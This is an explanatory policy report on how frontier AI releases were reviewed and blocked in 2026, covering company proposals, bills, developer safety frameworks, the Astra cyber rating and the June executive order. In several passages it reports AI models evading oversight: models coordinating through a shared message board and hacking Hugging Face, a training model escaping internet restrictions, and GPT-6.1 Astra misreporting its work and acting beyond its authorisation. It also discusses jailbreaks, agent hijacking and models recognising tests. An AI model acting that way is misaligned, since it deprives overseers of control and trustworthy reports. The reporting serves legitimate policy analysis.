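Anthropic has argued that the government should have the power to block models. On 10 June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should go through testing and auditing, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. If a model did not meet high safety standards, he wrote, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Two days later, the Commerce Department reversed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

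Amodei explained that Anthropic had favoured transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because laws written before the risks were clear might have missed the real ones. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory.

His proposal attached conditions to the power:

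- A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised.
- The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner.
- The government could block a model that it judged an unacceptable risk in light of that assessment, but only for those four risks.
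- The law would have to protect developers against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The June order met only some of these conditions. It concerned hacking, one of the four risks, but the government published no independent assessment and set no test. Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was an unacceptable risk. It had already accepted the government's power, so its dispute was with the standard and the process.

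That position is consistent, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 would have passed under Amodei's own system. An independent tester might have concluded from Amazon's report that the rest of the safeguards were weak too. Amodei did not define "unacceptable risks", and most of the disagreement in June was about what the phrase should cover.

### The companies' proposals from June to November

OpenAI had published its framework for regulating frontier AI eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's framework for being most specific about preemption (a federal law overriding state laws) and much vaguer about how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. A developer cannot tell from such a framework what it would have to show before a release. OpenAI had favoured outside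 checks in principle for years. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes an early essay in which Altman called it important that companies like his "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems".

In July the discussion turned from releases to the speed of development. A letter known as "Pacing the Frontier" asked people to prepare for the possibility of slowing frontier AI, and the debate that followed was about when a slowdown would be wise, according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The debate became more urgent when it emerged that OpenAI's models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. OpenAI noticed this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. A rule about public release would not have prevented either event,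 because they happened during training and testing.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, the same day as Chen's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (2026). He summarised the three steps in his November sequel. Companies should give embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the firm, the kind of access employees have. Democratic governments and industry should jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States should also seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. None of these steps requires a model to pass a test before release. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, while critics feared that tighter rules would favour established companies.

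On 30 November Amodei returned to approval, with what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary with a detailed outline, set out its five principles:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, and also before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
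2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. The government could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, under a defined administrative procedure.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and the agency could lengthen the wait.
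5. An agency, for which Amodei suggests CAISSI, would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. It could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a threshold without meeting the requirements.

The fifth principle goes furthest beyond his June proposal. That proposal required the government to find that a model posed an unacceptable risk. Under the new principle, a model could be too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger, so in practice the developer would have to show that it had met the requirements. This is a limited form of the burden-of-proof argument. Whether it would halt releases depends on what the agency required. The problem Anthropic described in June would return if safeguards had to stop every jailbreak, but might not if they had to stop only the dangerous ones.

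The waiting period in the fourth principle would restrict a company from using its own model to build the next one, but it would not by itself stop customers from using the model in the meantime. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that under Amodei's plan companies would stay liable for harm even when they complied, and that states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

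The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. According to People Matters, they proposed two shared principles. The industry would set limits, adjustable over time, on how far superintelligence may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each capability threshold. The main question at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

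The OpenAI proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer more plainly than Amodei does, but ties that burden to gains in capability. Neither principle includes a separate test for public release, so a new model that stayed below the next threshold would apparently need no new demonstration. The proposal also lacks an enforcer. According to InfoCom's report, it leaves open how anyone would impose the limits and what part governments would play.

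The thresholds would also be hard to measure. OpenAI wants to define them partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November. Yet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that he accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check, and a company could hardly use such figures to prove to a regulator that it was below a threshold.

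Neither leader proposed to stop selling models. Both companies delayed or paused some training that autumn but kept releasing frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports.

Anthropic's lobbying also fits poorly with Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but told readers to judge the company by its actions. By his account, quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. That power is narrower than the one Amodei asked for in June and much narrower than his fifth principle. Bullock understood Anthropic to be saying that the draft was a mistake, but he did not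 find that explanation plausible. Supporting a bill that contains the fifth principle would be better evidence of Anthropic's commitment than another essay.

### Bills in Congress

Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Two bills come close to requiring approval, but neither sets up the kind of system Amodei describes.

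Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer could comply even if its model performed badly, because the bill's condition is only participation.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. As Common Dreams describes it, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. During the pause, a developer could not get an exemption by showing that its model was safe. The bill comes closer to a halt than any other American proposal, and its sponsors intend it to cause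 one.

Both bills lapse in January 2027, when the new Congress meets, unless they pass first or someone reintroduces them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. 80,000 Hours, an organisation whose podcast argues for slowing AI development, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat agreed, that would require 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, expects that a bill able to win that many votes today might be too weak to be useful. He thinks narrower steps have better prospects, such as funding CAISSI through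 a budget or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto.

### Where the sides part

Hardly anyone in this debate argues for releasing frontier models untested. One disagreement is over how much a new law would add to what companies and governments already do. Requiring approval would mostly add delay if existing rules can already stop a dangerous model. But if developers can satisfy those rules with a report and then release the model anyway, the power to refuse release would be a substantial change.

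People also disagree about whether a model can pass. Amodei assumes in his proposals that a careful developer can meet a demanding standard, while Anthropic assumed in its June statement that nobody can meet a standard of no jailbreaks. Both can be right only if the law allows some failures. The law would then have to define which failures are allowed, and officials and Anthropic already disagreed about that over Fable 5.

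The delays under discussion range from the couple of weeks that Altman expected for GPT-5.6, through the executive order's 30 days, to the open-ended wait that Scher and colleagues would accept. Someone can consistently support a delay of a couple of weeks and reject an open-ended one. Views on the harm from delay differ as much. David Sacks worried about America's lead over China and OpenAI about defenders' access to good tools, while Sanders and Casar think the danger is great enough to justify stopping anyway. Better evidence about delays could settle part of the disagreement between Sacks and the supporters of a short review, but it would do little to persuade Sanders and Casar, who would support stopping even if it did considerable harm.

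## What developers' own rules require before a release

How much a licensing law would add depends partly on what developers already require of themselves. The largest developers have each published a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities and the protections the company commits to if a model acquires them. The companies write, apply and can revise these frameworks themselves, so a framework restrains a developer only as far as its leaders and board are willing to enforce it.

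### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or has to stay unreleased. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three developers' policies by a group that tests AI models, found much the same approach in each:

1. The developer describes something very harmful that a model might help people do, or might do by itself. One example is helping a beginner make a known biological weapon.
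2. It tests its models for that ability, typically during training, before release and again afterwards.
3. It commits itself to a response if a model has the ability. The response may be extra safeguards or tighter security, and the developer stops development and deployment if these are not enough.

Reaching a threshold therefore doesn't usually forbid a release, but it changes what the company has to do first.

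A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable in testing than it is. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. The company still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of ability. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it in the same way, as cheaply, or as widely without frontier AI.

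| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
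| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or for several months makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only tighter security, which is not much of an obstacle to release. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The 2025 framework did not define those safeguards, and it committed OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had defined them.

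Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as outside testing or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company prepares a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, what would prevent it and how much risk is left. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.

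OpenAI's leadership can reject that recommendation, though a board committee oversees its decisions. Nobody outside the company has a veto, and outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks the model needs deeper testing and can find a suitable evaluator. Who does the work inside the company is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

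OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. The separate Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could presumably drop those extra practices without breaking either law.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, with catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help expert teams create new weapons that might do far more damage than past catastrophes. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between novices making known weapons and experts making new ones.

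For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that block help with chemical or biological weapons, and security measures that guard against theft of the model. It first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the threshold. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, because a developer that waited might release a dangerous model in the meantime.

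CB-2 leaves more to judgement. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the test report it published at launch), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both findings can be true, because a model may help an expert team a good deal without enabling it to create a new and far worse weapon. But Anthropic decides how much help crosses the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

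Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of concerns about hacking, which neither threshold covers. A developer's formal thresholds therefore don't include every reason it might withhold a model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other developers published comparable rules in 2025: Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework), Meta (Frontier AI Framework) and Elon Musk's xAI (Risk Management Framework). The table describes the 2025 versions.

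| Developer | Threshold | Required response | Who decides | Can the company refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons, hacking and automated AI research | Safeguards, and a written case that they are adequate | Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council | Yes, until they accept the case |
| Meta | High if the model significantly helps with a catastrophic attack; Critical if it uniquely makes one possible | At High, keep the model unreleased until safeguards reduce the risk; at Critical, stop development | Senior company leaders | Yes, at both levels |
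| xAI | Test scores, such as answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions on biological and chemical weapons | Training and filters that bring the score below the limit | Company staff responsible for each risk | Yes, because the score is a condition of deployment |

In each case the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model. xAI's rule looks the easiest to check because it is numerical, but the result depends on which questions the company puts in the test. A rule like Google DeepMind's can take more evidence into account, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company applied it strictly.

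### What happens when rivals don't follow the rules

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their own requirements if competitors take fewer precautions. OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

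Fortune (2025) summarised the clause as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to such a release, but the summary leaves out the conditions. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The new framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, and the test became whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger.

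The clause makes sense if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether the overall risk had risen. Keeping safeguards stronger than one careless rival's is also a weak limit, because several companies could each lower theirs most of the way to that rival's level. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in February 2025 that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

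Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. It also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

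This commitment is strongest when a company is well ahead, which is also when a pause hurts it least. Someone also has to decide who is ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (September 2026), thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear lead at the top of the market. He proposed that it hold back new models at the level of Opus or Mythos until about the end of the year, unless a rival plausibly caught up. Anthropic released new Fable and Mythos models in November.

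OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI argues that common standards would remove this disadvantage. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it sets binding minimums, the clauses about rivals would matter less.

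### The release ladder

A developer that is unsure about a model can release it in stages, to successively larger groups. The model usually goes first to the company's own staff, then to government testers, then to trusted partners, and then to the public with safeguards. For some models, the last stage is releasing weights that anyone can download. Developers often skip a stage or keep a model at one stage indefinitely. Staged release dates back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in progressively larger versions over nine months because it feared misuse.

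Developers use models internally before releasing them, and this use can already be dangerous. After its models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI divided its process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, models have no live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape these controls, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

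OpenAI has voluntary agreements with two government testers, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and took control in about half of their attempts. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. The tests improved the product but were not a condition for its release.

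After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to have its engineers help with the testing. Officials can therefore test such a model before its broad release, but the promise doesn't give them the power to stop the release.

The developer, or sometimes the government, then selects trusted partners to receive access. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview at this stage, limiting it to the organisations in Project Glasswing. 9to5Google reported that Google also restricted access at first to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September 2026.

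OpenAI has released a series of products for this stage. GPT-5.5-Cyber was an early version for vetted defenders, and in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the new model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. All approved Daybreak Red customers were to get it over the following weeks, and they got access to the older GPT-5.6 Cyber on launch day. Each new model can start under the tightest restrictions while its predecessor opens to a larger group.

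According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber had by then helped its researchers find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. These results show why defenders want early access and why OpenAI would not give it to everyone. Fortune also reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

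A developer can sell a safeguarded public version that keeps most of a model's usefulness without its most dangerous abilities. The developer can still monitor its use, add classifiers and close accounts. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because users can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it where nobody is monitoring. A safeguard that is adequate for a hosted model may therefore be nearly useless for an open-weight one. OpenAI's framework treats a decision to publish weights as a change that may need new reports, and testers should retrain the model as an attacker would.

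### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it says it has strengthened the safeguards with each launch since. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI would also pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

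OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the announcement changed what the company's researchers could do with Astra. Code written by Astra had to run in stronger isolation, and an automated system monitored the model whenever it used tools. If the system flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

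On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also got from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-defended operating system. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a newer set of 20 flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

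OpenAI judged in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it began the rollout two days later. Most users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and it refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. The company expected the public version to interrupt more legitimate work than it wants in the long run.

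The highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, Critical, delayed and restricted Astra but didn't keep it from the public. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August 2026 it still described the update as future work. Some of Astra's training stopped for two weeks, after which smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It could be argued that these controls specified the safeguards, but OpenAI was still working out what Critical required when it had a nearly finished model to sell, which is a poor time to set a standard.

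The new controls did not work quite as planned either. On 20 September another OpenAI model in training got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. That appears to be well over the half hour OpenAI had allowed its staff in August. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions.

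### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, which is the clearest refusal to release a model. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded what OpenAI calls its scope and authorisation, by going ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

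*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions.

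GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved for people who were using it normally, so jailbreaks were not the problem. The reported reasons for shelving it did not include a new level of dangerous ability either. GPT-6 Astra was already Critical and on sale, so a capability threshold alone would not explain why OpenAI released that model and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes refuse to release its own model. It is weaker evidence that safety rules can overcome commercial pressure, since an assistant that misreports its work is also a bad product. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The company also hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later GPT-6 models, so it did not abandon the underlying technology.

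### Safety cases

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published guidelines for a more demanding kind of review, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries where accidents can be very serious already use safety cases. Unlike a checklist, which can show that a company ran certain tests, a safety case has to explain why the results justify the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe.

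OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. The guidelines also recommend tracking how well models recognise that they are being tested, and setting a threshold at which work has to stop. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, which would make the results poor evidence for any safety case.

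The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, however, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and acknowledged that its requirements were slowing releases. The guidelines will constrain the company if it stops a training run because the argument is weak, but the document will add little to the Safeguards Report if staff write it after the leadership has decided to go ahead.

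### Whether any rule demands a model without jailbreaks

None of these frameworks requires a model to resist every jailbreak before release. Meta's requires safeguards to reduce the risk, and Google DeepMind's requires an internal body to find them adequate. xAI's limit allows a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions it should refuse. Anthropic released Fable 5 after writing that full resistance was probably impossible, and its protections against weapons misuse focus on preventing sustained help and universal jailbreaks.

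One passage in OpenAI's framework comes closest to requiring models to be robust to jailbreaks. It lists several arguments the company can make about a model, one of which is that malicious users cannot cause severe harm because the model refuses and is robust to jailbreaks. OpenAI can instead show that its monitoring would catch an attacker before the damage became unacceptable, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. A model with known jailbreaks could pass on either of these two grounds.

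OpenAI applied its strictest cyber standard to Astra and released it, even though people could sometimes jailbreak the model. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later detection may stop many of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse, so the failure rate of the whole system may be lower.

The standard still strictly limits what a jailbreak may unlock. OpenAI wrote that a Critical model's safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems. A single narrow jailbreak that reliably gave an attacker this ability would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. A jailbreak that produced code that weaker public models could also write, as Anthropic says Amazon's did, would clearly not violate it. OpenAI's reviewers also consider what rivals'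 models already make possible.

The frameworks differ most from the June order in what they require after a weakness is found. Under its framework, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. That review could lead OpenAI to withdraw the model, but withdrawal is not automatic. If the government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for recall, as Anthropic understood it to have done with Fable 5, its rule would be stricter than any these developers have set for themselves.

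## What governments can require before a release

No leading developer's framework makes a model wait until nobody can jailbreak it. A government could set a stricter rule, but officials who "review" a model may have very little say over its release. They might hold any of four powers:

- The power to be informed lets officials demand safety plans, test results or reports of incidents.
- The power to test lets them examine the model themselves or appoint someone to do it.
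- The power to choose early users lets them decide which organisations get a model before the public does.
- The power to block lets them forbid a release or withdraw a model that is already in use.

Only the power to block can legally halt releases. The other three can still delay a release if the developer has to wait for officials to finish, or fears what they might do if it goes ahead without them. In the summer of 2026, the US government used all three on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 while maintaining that it had no power to block the model.

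### Section 3 of the June executive order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers the release of frontier models. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework.

Officials use a test of how good a model is at hacking to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before making that determination. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

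Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can work together to select trusted partners for early access.

The order allows up to 30 days for review before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as a wait before public release, but the order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore shortened only the review. A developer could spend 30 days in review and then several more weeks serving only approved partners, or it could finish much sooner.

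The test for whether a model is covered measures what the model can do, so being covered doesn't mean it has failed. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was instead about how well its safeguards held. The order doesn't specify which jailbreaks officials would tolerate, or what happens if they dislike what they find during the 30 days. Coverage also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

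The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified. The public also won't get to comment on the criteria, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. The firm also expected foreign developers to have difficulty handing unreleased models to an American signals intelligence agency, because their own governments might see this as a security risk.

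Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, also covers any "preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Two provisions at the end of the order limit this protection. One preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as export controls. The other provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that believed officials were effectively requiring a licence would therefore need another legal ground to sue.

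Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit, because that would have required a statute and the order doesn't invoke one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* accepts that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", but argues that the same section creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. Both points can be right. Congress could later supply the legal authority, and the hacking test would already be in place, though a mandatory system would also need tests for biology and loss of control.

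### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

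On 10 September the framework was still unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to it. He also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models before release.

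The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had still declined to produce key documents.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which abilities the government worries about most. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because officials could keep the questions secret and still say who makes each decision, how long it takes and how a developer can object.

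At least one developer, OpenAI, has used the process. Sam Altman said in early September that the company had submitted Astra for review, and he called the review "productive". The review did not prevent Astra's public release, despite the model's Critical rating. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials were lenient or were satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while officials were still writing the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the preview began, including at White House meetings with Altman in early June. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20.

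Altman told employees about the restriction on Wednesday 24 June. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing a report by The Information, quotes a memo in which he wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy. OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still called Altman and warned him not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies.

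The preview began on 26 June. About 20 companies could use the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Altman announced it on X as "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. In *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he says that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he dislikes "the government picking the customers".

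CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model to the public on Thursday, and that it widened the preview to customers worldwide in the meantime. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, 13 days after the date Altman said he had planned for an open launch.

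Engadget pointed out that this was quicker than the 30 days in the executive order, which is true if the count starts with the preview. But the government had been looking at the model for around six weeks, since OpenAI's first briefings, although for much of that time OpenAI was presumably still preparing it for release.

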